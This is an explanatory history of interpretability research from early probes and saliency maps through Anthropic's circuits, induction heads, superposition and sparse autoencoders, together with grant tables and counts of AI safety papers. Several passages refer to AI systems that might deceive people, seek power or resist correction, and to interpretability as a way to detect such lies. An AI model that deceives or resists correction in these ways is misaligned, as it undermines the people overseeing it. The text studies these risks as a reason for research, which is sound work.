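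The main tool was the probe. As a network reads a sentence, it represents each word as a long list of numbers, h. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a fact about the sentence from that list, for instance whether the subject is plural:

P(plural) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v · h + c))

Researchers keep the network fixed and adjust only the probe's parameters, v and c, using sentences whose answers they know. If the probe then does well on new sentences, they conclude that h contains information about plurals. Researchers had published such studies by 2016.

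Such a conclusion can be wrong because the probe learns too. In 2018 Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman trained probes to identify parts of speech, and ran the same experiment on an untrained network with random weights. Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019), in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, report that the probes on the random network were also quite accurate. Zhang and Bowman's explanation was that even random weights preserve the identity of nearby words. Given enough examples, a probe can learn for itself that "dog" is a noun.

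A probe's accuracy therefore means little without a comparison. If a probe scores 92% on a trained network and 85% on one with random weights, training can account for only 7 points. Zhang and Bowman's comparison resembles the one that Adebayo's group made for saliency maps at about the same time. Researchers in both language and vision had learned that a tool can seem to explain a network while mostly reflecting the input.

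Mario Giulianelli and colleagues trained a probe to read from a network's internal numbers whether a verb's subject was singular or plural, and traced when and where the network stored this information. When the probe made a mistake, they changed the numbers slightly in the direction that would correct it, and the network's own predictions also improved. This was more convincing evidence than a probe's accuracy alone, because it showed that the network used the information.

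Other researchers studied attention. In a transformer, each attention head assigns weights to the words of a sentence, which determine how much each word contributes to the next step. In 2018 David Mareček and Rudolf Rosa used the attention weights of a translation network to reconstruct the structure of sentences, and often recovered short phrases but seldom longer ones. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), later experiments on Google's language model BERT found that attention both matched syntax and affected how the model handled it. Attention weights are still an incomplete explanation, because they do not show what later layers do with a word.

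Researchers also looked for single neurons that tracked a recognisable property. Alec Radford of OpenAI published such a study in 2017, and others linked individual neurons to syntax, bias or particular strings of words. Critics replied that a large model is more than the sum of its parts.

### Crowded workshops

Adebayo and colleagues cite fourteen recent contributions to saliency methods in one sentence, three from 2013 or 2014 and eleven from 2016 to 2018. Their selection is far from a full count, but it fits Gunning and Aha's observation that explainability workshops had multiplied at the main conferences on machine learning, AI and human-computer interaction.

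Alishahi and her co-organisers held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, on the analysis of language models, at a leading language processing conference in October 2018. They received 75 submissions, and more than 600 people signed up. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that many researchers in this area had struggled to find an audience, and that the workshop immediately became one of the most popular in the field.

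In 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) gave interpretability its own track at its main conference. Chai, Schluter and Tetreault (2020) explained in *ACL2020 Program Co-Chairs Report* that researchers were pushing for ever better performance and needed to understand how the best models behaved. ACL 2020's *General Conference Statistics* (2020) lists 95 submissions to the track, of which 29, or 30.5%, were accepted. The conference accepted 25.2% of all reviewed papers, or 22.7% if the total includes papers that authors withdrew or organisers rejected without review. Interpretability papers therefore did somewhat better than average, but they made up only about 3% of the papers reviewed.

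By 2020, interpretability was therefore an established subject in both vision and language, with its own methods, critics and venues. Safety motivation had almost no role in starting it, and the vision work began two years before OpenAI was founded.

### The question that neither group asked

Neither group set out to fully explain how a network computes its answers. A saliency map shows which pixels matter but not what the network does with them. LIME treats the model as a black box. DARPA's users needed to know when to trust a system, which does not require understanding its computations. Gunning and Aha thought that describing a system's inner workings was inadequate for such users. They noted that early AI programs could list every step of their reasoning, and that such a summary "does not yield a sufficient explanation".

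Language researchers came closer, but they usually asked whether a network contained a concept that linguists already had. For the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are missing," a full account would show how the network identifies "keys" as the subject, stores that it is plural, ignores the nearer word "cabinet" and uses the stored information to choose "are" over "is". Giulianelli's group could find the stored information and change it, but they did not work out the rest of the calculation from the network's weights.

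A few of DARPA's researchers were moving towards a search for the mechanisms inside neural networks. Gunning's slides from November 2017 describe a team, led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN, that planned to label what individual neurons respond to and to build an "audit trail" showing the path of the most strongly activated units for a chosen output. This is only a partial explanation, because a list of active units does not show how the weights between them produce the output. But the military was funding the work, so the search for internal mechanisms would probably have at least begun even if there had been no safety researchers.

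## Circuits and the mechanistic interpretability community

Chris Olah wanted a fuller explanation than most researchers in explainable AI and language analysis were looking for. In 2017, while he worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group, he and his colleagues began publishing illustrated articles about image networks in the online journal *Distill*. He later started an interpretability team at OpenAI, which published a series called the Circuits thread in *Distill* between March 2020 and April 2021. In 2021 he left with Amodei and others to found Anthropic, where he turned to language models.

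In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Olah compares a trained network to a compiled program whose source code nobody wrote. The network's parameters correspond to the program, and its architecture to the computer that runs it. To recover something like source code, a researcher has to find the program's variables and work out what the instructions do to them.

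The network's variables are features, such as a curve, a floppy ear or a car wheel. In an image network, a single neuron often responds to one such feature. Olah's team started with random noise and adjusted the image until a neuron responded strongly, then used the resulting picture to label the neuron. The weights that connect neurons are the network's instructions. Researchers can interpret a weight only once they know what the neurons at both ends detect. For example, one neuron detects cars by responding to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. Olah calls such a combination of features and weights a circuit.

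The team studied curve detectors most thoroughly and wrote two papers on them alone. They eventually rewrote the whole circuit from scratch, using only their understanding of how it worked. That is a much harder test of an explanation than checking whether a saliency map looks sensible.

### Olah's reasons and his choice of word

Olah's safety argument is that ordinary testing covers only the situations somebody thought to test. He would like to be able to say that a model will never deliberately do a certain harmful thing in any situation. If researchers knew all of a model's features and circuits, they might be able to show that none could lead to that behavior. He called this a "spiritual North Star" and an ambitious, even "crazy" goal that nobody was close to reaching.

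Olah is also simply curious. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he compared neural networks to an alien organism that had landed on Earth with remarkable abilities and that everyone would rush to study. In the 2023 talk he said he was most moved emotionally by the belief that networks are full of "beautiful structure". He also said he had an enormous advantage over neuroscientists, because he could read every neuron, knew the strength of every connection and could repeat an experiment on exactly the same network.

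Olah would therefore probably have done much of the work on image networks even if he had not feared catastrophe. Concern about safety better explains what happened after 2021, when the founders of a new company made interpretability a central part of its research.

Olah chose the word "mechanistic" to persuade sceptics to take a second look at interpretability, a reason that had little to do with safety. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote posts from 2024 in which he recalled a walk with a senior colleague shortly before Olah left Google Brain. The colleague, whom saliency maps had put off the whole subject, told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah's team was trying to find out how a network's weights carry out an algorithm, and he wanted a term that distinguished this from methods that highlight pixels. The word first appeared publicly in the Circuits thread in 2020, two years after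 Adebayo's group had shown that some saliency maps hardly change when the network's weights are random.

### How a model continues ABABA

At Anthropic, Olah's group applied the approach to transformers. The group's best-known discovery is a circuit of two attention heads that continues repeated patterns. Catherine Olsson, who had worked on the contest for unrestricted adversarial examples, was the first author of the 2022 paper on it.

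Suppose a model has read A B A B A and has to predict the next letter.

1. In an early layer, a head at each position copies information from the position just before. Each B now carries a record that an A preceded it, and the second and third As carry a record that a B preceded them.
2. In a later layer, a second head, called an induction head, works at the last A. It searches for positions whose record matches the current letter, A, and finds the two Bs.
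3. The induction head copies the letter at those positions, which raises the model's score for B.

The search in the second step uses the standard attention formula. The head gives each position i a match score sᵢ and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of position i = e^(sᵢ) / (sum of e^(sⱼ) over all positions j)

Say the score is 4 for each matching record and 0 for the other three positions. Since e⁴ is 54.6, each B gets 54.6 / (2 × 54.6 + 3) = 0.49 of the attention. The two Bs together get 97%, and the As share the remaining 3%.

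The circuit needs at least two layers, because the induction head uses the first head's records. The circuit doesn't depend on which letters or words are involved, so it also works on combinations that never occurred in training. If a story introduces a Dr Kowalczyk, the model suggests the same surname after the next "Dr".

Olah reports that most of a model's induction heads form within a short period of training, producing a visible bump in the curve that tracks the model's errors. He also reports evidence, which he described only as "non-trivial", that a more general version of these heads drives in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples earlier in the same text.

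Even so, the two heads are only part of an explanation. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that some researchers want to trace the whole path from input to output. By that standard, an explanation would also have to show how the model recognises ABABA as a repeating pattern and how attention to the Bs produces the answer.

### More features than neurons

Most neurons in a language model respond to many unrelated things, which makes its circuits much harder to read than those in an image network. Olah's explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a combination of neurons. Anthropic's researchers built small networks that did this, some of which fitted five features into two dimensions.

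If the five features point in evenly spaced directions, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. Activating one feature then also produces a false reading of cos 72° = 0.31 on each of its neighbours, which the network can remove by discarding weak signals. This interference becomes a problem when several features are active at once. If each feature is active 1% of the time, two or more are active together on only about one input in a thousand. If each is active half the time, this happens on 81% of inputs. Superposition therefore causes little interference when features are rare, and language has many rare features. Olah gave himself as an example, since a language model has information about him but his name seldom comes up.

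Superposition threatens his safety goal directly, because a rare feature hidden among others could produce behaviour nobody anticipated. In early 2023 he thought the value of mechanistic interpretability for safety would "rise or fall" on this problem. He also recommended it to outsiders, because it was mathematically rich and they could work on it without much computing power.

### A second community

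Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the split between the older language researchers and the newcomers as a historical accident. In 2020, machine learning research was mostly about image recognition. Saphra found that over three times as many of that year's papers at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, cited the main computer vision conference as cited any language conference. The study of circuits was new in computer vision, but when Olah's group moved to language, its aims and methods largely continued work that others were already doing there.

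Many of the people who followed came from outside language research, and some from outside machine learning. They often joined because of arguments that language models posed an existential risk and that understanding the models better might reduce it. MATS, a training programme in which newcomers do research with an experienced mentor, has been one of their main ways into the field since 2021. Its summer 2024 programme included ten weeks of research in Berkeley, with mechanistic interpretability among the subjects. One participant went on to co-found Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools. Student societies at elite universities also discussed existential risk and mechanistic interpretability over meals.

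Until mid-2023, the newcomers posted most of their results on LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and chat servers, or presented them at invitation-only workshops. Some members of the community opposed formal publication because they feared it would help others build more dangerous systems. Many established researchers did not know the new community existed, and the newcomers may have taken their absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

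When the two groups met, the older group complained that the newcomers were repeating its work. Yonatan Belinkov, a co-founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote in 2023 that an important new paper ignored a large body of research from the previous five years. Jacob Andreas joked that the time of year for reinventing probing had come round again. Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that the newcomers often reinvented methods and rediscovered findings, but credit them with the "newfound popularity" of interpretability as a whole. Saphra and Wiegreffe had worked on the older side of the divide, so their credit to the newcomers carries some weight.

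Their evidence includes a remark by Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, who had asked people about to start doctorates which subject excited them most. They overwhelmingly named mechanistic interpretability. Effective altruist charities had also given millions of dollars in research grants, and established researchers had begun to use the label for their own work.

However, the newcomers arrived just as language models became famous, and ChatGPT would have made many students curious about how such systems work even if nobody had feared a catastrophe. Interpretability also had an audience before the newcomers arrived. A mechanistic interpretability workshop in 2025 attracted over 600 people, about as many as had signed up for the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, although machine learning had grown enormously in between. The newcomers probably account for much of the excitement about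 mechanistic interpretability, but a smaller share of the growth of interpretability as a whole.

### Three tools and their precursors

Activation patching is one way to find out which part of a model is responsible for an answer. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and saves the internal numbers from the first run. The researcher then repeats the second prompt but replaces one component's numbers with the saved ones. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carried the information about the location. A simple measure of the effect is

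(patched score − second score) / (first score − second score)

Here the score is the model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome". If the score is 4 on the first prompt, −4 on the second and 2 after patching, the component accounts for (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 75% of the difference.

Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the first use of patching on neural networks to two 2020 papers, one by Jesse Vig and colleagues and the other by Atticus Geiger and colleagues. Vig's group, which included Belinkov, was studying gender bias in language models, a concern that doesn't depend on believing AI could cause a catastrophe. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, who had worked with Olah at Anthropic, instead credited the technique to a 2022 paper on editing a model's factual knowledge. He considered the technique mechanistic interpretability, but not the paper. The newcomers used patching routinely but did not invent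 it.

The evidence from attention heads is more favourable. In 2019 Kevin Clark and colleagues found that some heads in BERT matched grammatical relations, Elena Voita and colleagues showed that heads specialise, and Olga Kovaleva and colleagues described heads with predictable patterns. They mostly described heads one at a time. Anthropic's researchers explained how two heads in different layers work together, and linked this mechanism to a change that appears during training. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that this went beyond the earlier work and say it excited the older community.

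The third tool, sparse coding, is a way of undoing superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a model's internal numbers, x, as a much longer list of feature strengths, f, most of which are zero, and then tries to reconstruct x from the list:

minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the strengths in f)

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, and λ sets the penalty for using features. Suppose λ is 0.5 and a feature has a strength of 2, so its penalty is 1. Training will keep the feature if it reduces the reconstruction error from 5 to 1, but remove it if it only reduces the error from 5 to 4.7. The few features that remain for any given text are often easier to interpret than neurons.

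Language researchers had been interested in sparse representations since at least 2018, when Anant Subramanian and colleagues used them to make word representations more interpretable. Shauli Ravfogel, a critic of the newcomers' claims, allowed that the autoencoder might be new but suspected that many of the findings could have been made without it. Amodei says the technique already existed in signal processing and that Anthropic applied it to language models "in parallel with others".

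The "others" included Hoagy Cunningham, Lee Sharkey and colleagues, who published at about the same time as Anthropic, so neither group was indispensable. But Sharkey also worked on AI safety, so their work is poor evidence that sparse autoencoders would have been applied to language models without the safety motive. Anthropic then used them on a scale that no university could easily have matched, and found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, including one for "genres of music that express discontent". Many other groups published papers on sparse autoencoders after 2023.

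The newcomers took activation patching from academic researchers, contributed substantially to the study of attention heads, and adapted an older idea to find features in much larger models. The complaint that they neglected earlier work is fair, but it doesn't show that they only renamed that work.

### The grants and their dates

Open Philanthropy's earliest recorded interpretability funding was part of a larger round. *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) reports a total of $14,459,002, which also paid for work on human feedback, truthful AI and measuring risks. The recipients included David Bau of Northeastern University, who studies the insides of language models. The record gives no separate figure for interpretability, so the table below leaves this round out.

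Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2023) describes a later grant supporting Sam Marks, a postdoctoral researcher in Bau's laboratory. Open Philanthropy (2024) then gave Bau nearly twice as much as in his previous grant. Good Ventures' *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research* (2024) describes plans by Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas to study whether language models form internal models of their users and of themselves.

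Some of the money was for teaching. Geiger's research group received funds for course materials and mentoring as well as research (Good Ventures' *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group — Interpretability Work* (2024)), and Good Ventures' *Sincxpress Education — Mechanistic Interpretability Course Development* (2025) describes a grant to develop an online course. Longterm Wiki's *Leap Labs — Interpretability Research* describes a grant for methods that work on any kind of model, which is not mechanistic research in Olah's sense. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Interpretability Research* gives the month of the Stanford gift.

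| Recipient | Date | Amount | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeastern (David Bau) | November 2022 | $562,128 | Open Philanthropy |
| FAR AI, a safety research non-profit (with Alex Tamkin) | December 2022 | $50,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| FAR AI (more interpretable alternative to the transformer) | March 2023 | $100,000 | Open Philanthropy, Longterm Wiki |
| Northeastern (Sam Marks) | September 2023 | $116,072 | Open Philanthropy |
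| Harvard (Wattenberg and Viégas) | January 2024 | $1,000,000 | Good Ventures |
| Northeastern (David Bau) | 2024 | $1,095,017 | Open Philanthropy |
| Atticus Geiger's research group | September 2024 | $737,000 | Good Ventures |
| Sincxpress Education | March 2025 | $30,000 | Good Ventures |
| Stanford (Christopher Potts) | April 2025 | $743,500 | Good Ventures, Longterm Wiki |
| Neel Nanda | Undated | $70,000 | Open Philanthropy |
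| Leap Labs | Undated | $230,000 | Longterm Wiki |
| EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory (Nora Belrose) | Undated | $2,642,273 | Open Philanthropy |

The grants total $7.38 million, and more than a third of that was for Belrose's work at EleutherAI over four years. The list may be incomplete, and it omits grants that covered interpretability along with other subjects, such as the $660,000 that Open Philanthropy gave MATS for its winter 2024–25 participants.

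The grants came too late to have started the field. The first round was in April 2022, two years after the Circuits thread began and four years after the first BlackboxNLP workshop. Of the $4.43 million in grants with a known date, 81% came in 2024 or later, and by 2024 Saphra and Wiegreffe already described the field as growing dramatically.

Some recipients also resemble the robustness grantees in that they had done related work before their grants. Geiger had helped to introduce activation patching in 2020, four years before his group's grant, and Wattenberg and Viégas had published on the internal geometry of BERT in 2019. They would probably have continued with other funding. Support for newcomers may have made more difference per dollar. Nanda received only $70,000 for independent research, and by 2025 he was running Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. However, he had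 already worked at Anthropic, so the grant did not bring him into the subject.

Marks, Bau, Belinkov and others published a paper on circuits made of sparse features in 2024. Belinkov had criticised the newcomers a year earlier for neglecting older research, so the grant for Marks's position helped to pay for work that brought the two communities together.

Companies probably spent far more than Open Philanthropy did. An interpretability team of fifteen, at $500,000 per person, would cost $7.5 million a year, slightly more than all the grants in the table combined. Much of the safety money in this field therefore probably came through Anthropic's own budget, which a grants database does not include.

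### Would companies have paid anyway?

One reply to Matthews's article was that AI companies would have done this research anyway. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei gives several commercial reasons to agree. Banks and others avoid AI in high-stakes work because nobody can set firm limits on its errors. The law requires mortgage lenders to explain their decisions, which can prevent them from using an opaque model. Some models predict DNA and protein sequences well but give scientists little biological insight, and interpretability has begun to help.

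These customers do not all need what Olah's group was building. A rejected mortgage applicant wants to know whether income or repayment history was the problem, and a method such as SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs, can give a usable answer. Knowing which attention heads took part would not help much. Gunning and Aha had made a similar point about the military's users. A bank's money would have gone mostly to explainable AI or to better testing. Scientists need something closer to Olah's work, because they want to learn what the model has discovered, but this need seems to have become a reason to fund it only recently.

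Amodei's history of the company also suggests that sales were not the original reason. Anthropic made mechanistic interpretability central to its work from the beginning, in 2021. Four years later, he wrote that the company "will be trying" to apply it commercially. A firm seeking an early return would hardly have waited so long. He puts the dangers first in the essay: systems that might deceive people or seek power, and users who might get help with biological or cyber weapons. He hopes for something like a medical scan that finds such problems before a model's release, and he set 2027 as the target for reliably detecting most of them.

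Amodei also urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability, and warned competitors that Anthropic would use it to gain an advantage if they did not. He would have had less reason to press them if ordinary demand had been enough. But his company was recruiting interpretability researchers, and he used the same essay to argue for export controls on chips, so he had an interest in describing the subject as both neglected and promising.

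By 2025 commercial motives had become easier to find, but the commercial argument is much stronger for the field's future than for its origins. Amodei mentions several companies that specialise in interpretability and says that Anthropic was investing in start-ups. Goodfire is one such company, and its researcher Tom McGrath co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) with non-profit researchers and academics from Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Northeastern, Tel Aviv University and the University of Melbourne. By then a company could hire experienced researchers and use published methods, so its investment in 2025 is weak evidence that it would have paid for the early research in 2021.

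### A wider term

The first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability took place at ICML in 2024. *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024), which announced it, called the workshop a "lagging indicator" that the subject was gaining legitimacy. The organisers already welcomed work outside "traditional" mechanistic interpretability if it led towards a principled understanding of a model's internals. The next workshop, at NeurIPS in 2025, invited papers that used a network's internal states to understand it, and promised "an expansive view" of what would count (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025).

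The third workshop, at ICML in Seoul in July 2026, had an even broader scope. *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026) invited work on all aspects of the subject, including applications and evaluations. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, defined it as "the study of how neural networks function". That definition would include Zeiler and Fergus's pictures from 2013 and the probes that language researchers built in 2016. It could even include saliency maps, which Olah had coined the term to exclude. Saphra and Wiegreffe had noticed in 2024 that members of the community were again using gradient-based attribution, a method related to saliency maps.

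The older workshop, BlackboxNLP, has adopted the newer term. Its *Call for Papers* (2025) lists mechanistic interpretability, in the narrower sense of reverse engineering, as one topic alongside saliency and probing. A measure of the field's growth based on papers that use the phrase will therefore include some work that would have existed under another name.

The organisers of the 2026 workshop also planned a debate between "ambitious" and "pragmatic" approaches. Researchers on the ambitious side still want to reverse-engineer a network as completely as possible. Those on the pragmatic side use whatever information from inside a model helps with a particular task, such as detecting a lie, even if they don't understand most of the model's computation.

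### Timing, popularity and direction

Safety motivation had almost no effect on when researchers began to look inside language models, because they were already doing it by 2016. It probably brought forward the study of circuits in transformers. By 2020 academic researchers had activation patching and a growing literature on attention heads, so someone would probably have worked out how pairs of heads work together within a year or two of Anthropic's papers. The catalogues of millions of features might have taken longer, because they required access to a large commercial model and a company willing to spend computing power on research with no immediate product.

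Safety motivation had a larger effect on the subject's popularity, though this effect is harder to separate from that of the success of chatbots. Forums, training programmes and mentors gave people without a doctorate a way in, and fear of catastrophe gave them a reason to choose interpretability over better-established subjects. A university laboratory that studied grammar in neural networks could offer neither on the same scale. Without the safety community, interpretability would still have grown with language models, but fewer newcomers would have chosen it, and most would have entered through language research.

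Safety motivation most clearly affected the direction of research. Unlike most researchers in explainable AI and language analysis, Olah's group tried to recover the algorithm itself, including features nobody had thought to look for. Curiosity could have led Olah to the same question, but it would not have persuaded a company to organise a large research effort around it, or hundreds of newcomers to join. Researchers who wanted to rule out deliberate harm also had a reason to seek a complete account, since a partial one could miss the feature that mattered. The growth of the pragmatic approach suggests that many of them no longer expect a complete account soon, but safety still motivates them, since detecting deception is one of the tasks for which they want a partial account.

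## Citation counts and grant totals across the three fields

Robustness, interpretability and preference learning have separate histories, but several groups have counted papers from all three together. Toner and Acharya (2022) counted 15,197 in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. That was about 0.8% of the 1.9 million AI papers in the same collection.

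CSET had already grouped scientific papers into clusters by their citation links. Toner and Acharya searched for AI clusters in which at least 5% of the papers used one of their keywords, such as "adversarial example" or "human feedback". They found 42, many of them on unrelated topics such as spelling correction and electronic health records. After reading titles and samples of abstracts, they kept the eight clusters in which at least 40% of the papers looked relevant.

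| Field | Clusters | Papers | Relevant papers (estimate) | Most-cited work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 5,600 | The first deep-learning papers on adversarial examples |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 4,200 | Zeiler and Fergus's pictures of image networks |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 2,500 to 2,900 | A 2009 survey of robots that learn from demonstrations |

The estimates come from multiplying each cluster's size by the share that Toner and Acharya judged relevant. The estimate for reward learning is a range because they give two different shares for two of its clusters. Reward learning is also a broader subject than learning from people's comparisons. Most papers in its largest cluster are about robots that copy a human demonstration, a topic Toner and Acharya called a borderline inclusion.

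None of the most-cited works shows any sign of concern about catastrophe. Toner and Acharya took their three fields partly from a DeepMind article on safety and partly from the example topics that Open Philanthropy listed for its PhD fellowships. They counted everything published on those topics, regardless of why it was written. They acknowledge that much of the reward-learning work seemed to be done for other reasons, such as making robots more responsive to individual users.

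Where the growth happened also suggests motives other than AI safety. The European Union was a close second to the United States in interpretability, and Toner and Acharya suggest that the EU's data protection law may have encouraged research on explanations. Chinese research grew quickly in robustness and much less in interpretability. Neither pattern looks like the spread of an idea from the safety community, whose main organisations are in the United States and Britain.

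*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 list of research problems, is not among the most-cited papers of any of the three fields. Toner and Acharya found it in a ninth cluster of 1,268 papers, with Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. Since the clusters reflect citation links, it apparently had closer citation ties to books about the future of AI than to experiments on robustness. Many robustness researchers may still have read it, but its placement is evidence against the idea that it organised their field.

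The clusters also leave out some relevant work. Toner and Acharya dropped a cluster on language processing that included studies of how neural networks represent language, because they judged only 16% of it relevant. They warn that research on reward learning with deep networks may be in clusters about ordinary reinforcement learning. Much of the work that followed the 2017 preference paper could therefore be missing.

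### What counts as safety research

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project that publishes research statistics, reports a much larger number in *Still a drop in the bucket*, with about 45,000 articles on AI safety between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of AI research. ETO counts any research that focuses on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with minimal adverse side effects. CSET staff labelled a set of articles under this definition, and ETO used the labels to build a classifier for the rest.

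ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* lists robustness, explainability and reward specification among the topics that ordinarily count as AI safety research, along with bias and user training. A method for showing rejected borrowers which part of their application mattered therefore qualifies. Research agendas ordinarily do not, so *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* would probably be excluded.

The latest edition of ETO's *AI safety* covers 2019 to 2024. It gives no worldwide total, but the 11,829 articles with an American author are 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. Over the period, the number of articles grew by 66% for American authors, 119% for British authors and 365% for Chinese authors. The ten companies with the most articles include Robert Bosch, which makes car parts, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

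In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh selected papers partly by their stated motive. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for AI papers about safe, robust or aligned systems and added papers linked by citation to 11 influential works. They kept 383 of the 2,783 candidates published up to 1 November 2023, excluding any that did not state a clear need for safe AI.

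Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh counted papers on any kind of safety. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy data and outliers. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as an agent that resists correction, and it includes the few papers on existential risk. They also counted the 2018 test of saliency maps by Adebayo's group, a paper that shows no sign of concern about catastrophe. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh wanted to show that AI safety is broader than existential risk, and their sample favours that conclusion. As they acknowledge, it leaves out LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and most preprints, where people worried about catastrophe published much of their work.

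A 2026 LessWrong post, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, defines AI safety much more narrowly, as work on frontier systems and misalignment, and puts reliability and explainable AI in a separate class. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences, by their titles and abstracts.

| Count | Papers searched | What qualifies | Safety papers |
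|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | AI clusters, up to 2021 | Clusters about the three fields | 15,197 |
| ETO | English-language AI articles, 2018 to 2023 | Making AI work as intended without side effects | about 45,000 |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Mostly peer-reviewed papers, up to November 2023 | A stated need for safe AI | 383 |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Three conferences, 2019 to 2026 | Frontier systems and misalignment | 2,328 |

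The definition of safety research affects its measured growth rate as well as its size. ETO's count grew 312%, or about fourfold, between 2018 and 2023. The narrow count rose about elevenfold, from 9 papers in 2019 to 101 in 2023, and reached 999 in 2026 before that year's NeurIPS. The 2019 count cannot include much of that year's robustness research, because Carlini was then counting more than one new paper on adversarial examples every day. Combining the broad definition's size with the narrow definition's growth rate would make safety research look far more influential than either count supports.

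The meaning of "AI safety" has also widened to include matters such as mental wellbeing, as Fearnley and Habli (2025) describe in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*. Some of the growth in "AI safety" papers may therefore be older kinds of research under a newer name.

### Who writes the papers

The LessWrong post is also the best available evidence about who did the research. It reports a full-text search of about 2,300 safety papers for any of a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, either as an author's employer or in the acknowledgements. About 600 papers named at least one.

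In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a visible link to the safety community's organisations or money. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers that could be retrieved had one, or 16%. Linked papers made up 145 of the 945-paper increase in yearly output, or 15%. By the study's own estimate, about a tenth of the links were missed, and correcting for this would raise the figure to about 17%. So even under a definition that favours the safety community, about five-sixths of the growth came from researchers with no visible link.

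This figure may understate the community's influence, because a researcher with no link to it may have chosen the subject after reading a safety argument. The figure may also overstate that influence, because Google DeepMind is on the list and appears on 107 of the papers but has commercial reasons to do some of this research. The authors also admit that they were lax in crediting Mila, an academic institute in Montreal, with papers that its members had only co-written.

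Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, about 5% of the total. The Long-Term Future Fund, another charity that funds safety research, appears in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. Open Philanthropy was therefore by far the most important charitable funder, but most of the literature did not depend on it directly.

The growth in safety papers fits the spread of chatbots better than it fits the timing of the grants. The number of safety papers rose from 101 in 2023 to 370 in 2024, the largest proportional jump in the series, and much of the research presented in 2024 would have begun after ChatGPT's release. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that articles on large language models increased almost tenfold between 2019 and 2024. Most of the interpretability grants with known dates came in 2024 or later. But public warnings about AI risk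 also multiplied in 2023, so the timing doesn't rule out that safety arguments contributed.

Co-authorship records could show whether the community's ideas spread through collaboration. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keyword lists and a language model to select 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category.

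Their categories are safety and ethics, with ethics covering subjects such as bias and accountability. The safety keywords include "interpretability", "explainability" and "human feedback", so a DARPA-funded researcher who explains image classifiers can count as a safety researcher. The 83.1% is therefore weak evidence of how people who fear catastrophe work with the rest of machine learning. The two categories also overlap, since 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both lists.

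Nobody seems to have published the same kind of analysis for researchers with and without a safety motive. It would help show which group influenced the other. For example, if people from safety organisations often co-wrote outsiders' first interpretability papers, they probably influenced those researchers' choice of subject.

### The early grants

Safety funders had started making grants before most of these papers appeared. The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from new technology. *And the winners are…*, by its president (Tegmark, 2015), announced about $7 million over three years for 37 research teams, chosen from almost 300 proposals. The money came from a $10 million programme funded by Elon Musk, plus $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy. The average grant was about $190,000, roughly enough to fund one doctoral student for three years.

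The awards covered far more than the three fields. Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) and Tech News Tech Gadgets' *These are the projects Elon Musk is funding to prevent killer AI* (2017) describe several awards, and Grace (2015) reports another in *New funding for AI Impacts*.

| Field | Projects |
|---|---|
| Preference learning | Teaching AI what people prefer from their body language |
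| Interpretability | Manuela Veloso (Carnegie Mellon): AI systems that explain their decisions |
| Robustness | None among the examples |
| Other subjects | Aligning superintelligent systems with human values; the economic effects of AI; human control of weapons; an Oxford-Cambridge policy centre; AI Impacts, a forecasting project ($49,310) |

The table lists fewer than ten of the 37 projects, and reporters had reason to pick vivid ones, so it is a poor guide to how the programme split its money. It does show that the programme was aimed at risk from AI in general. Veloso's project resembled the Explainable AI programme that DARPA was planning in the same year.

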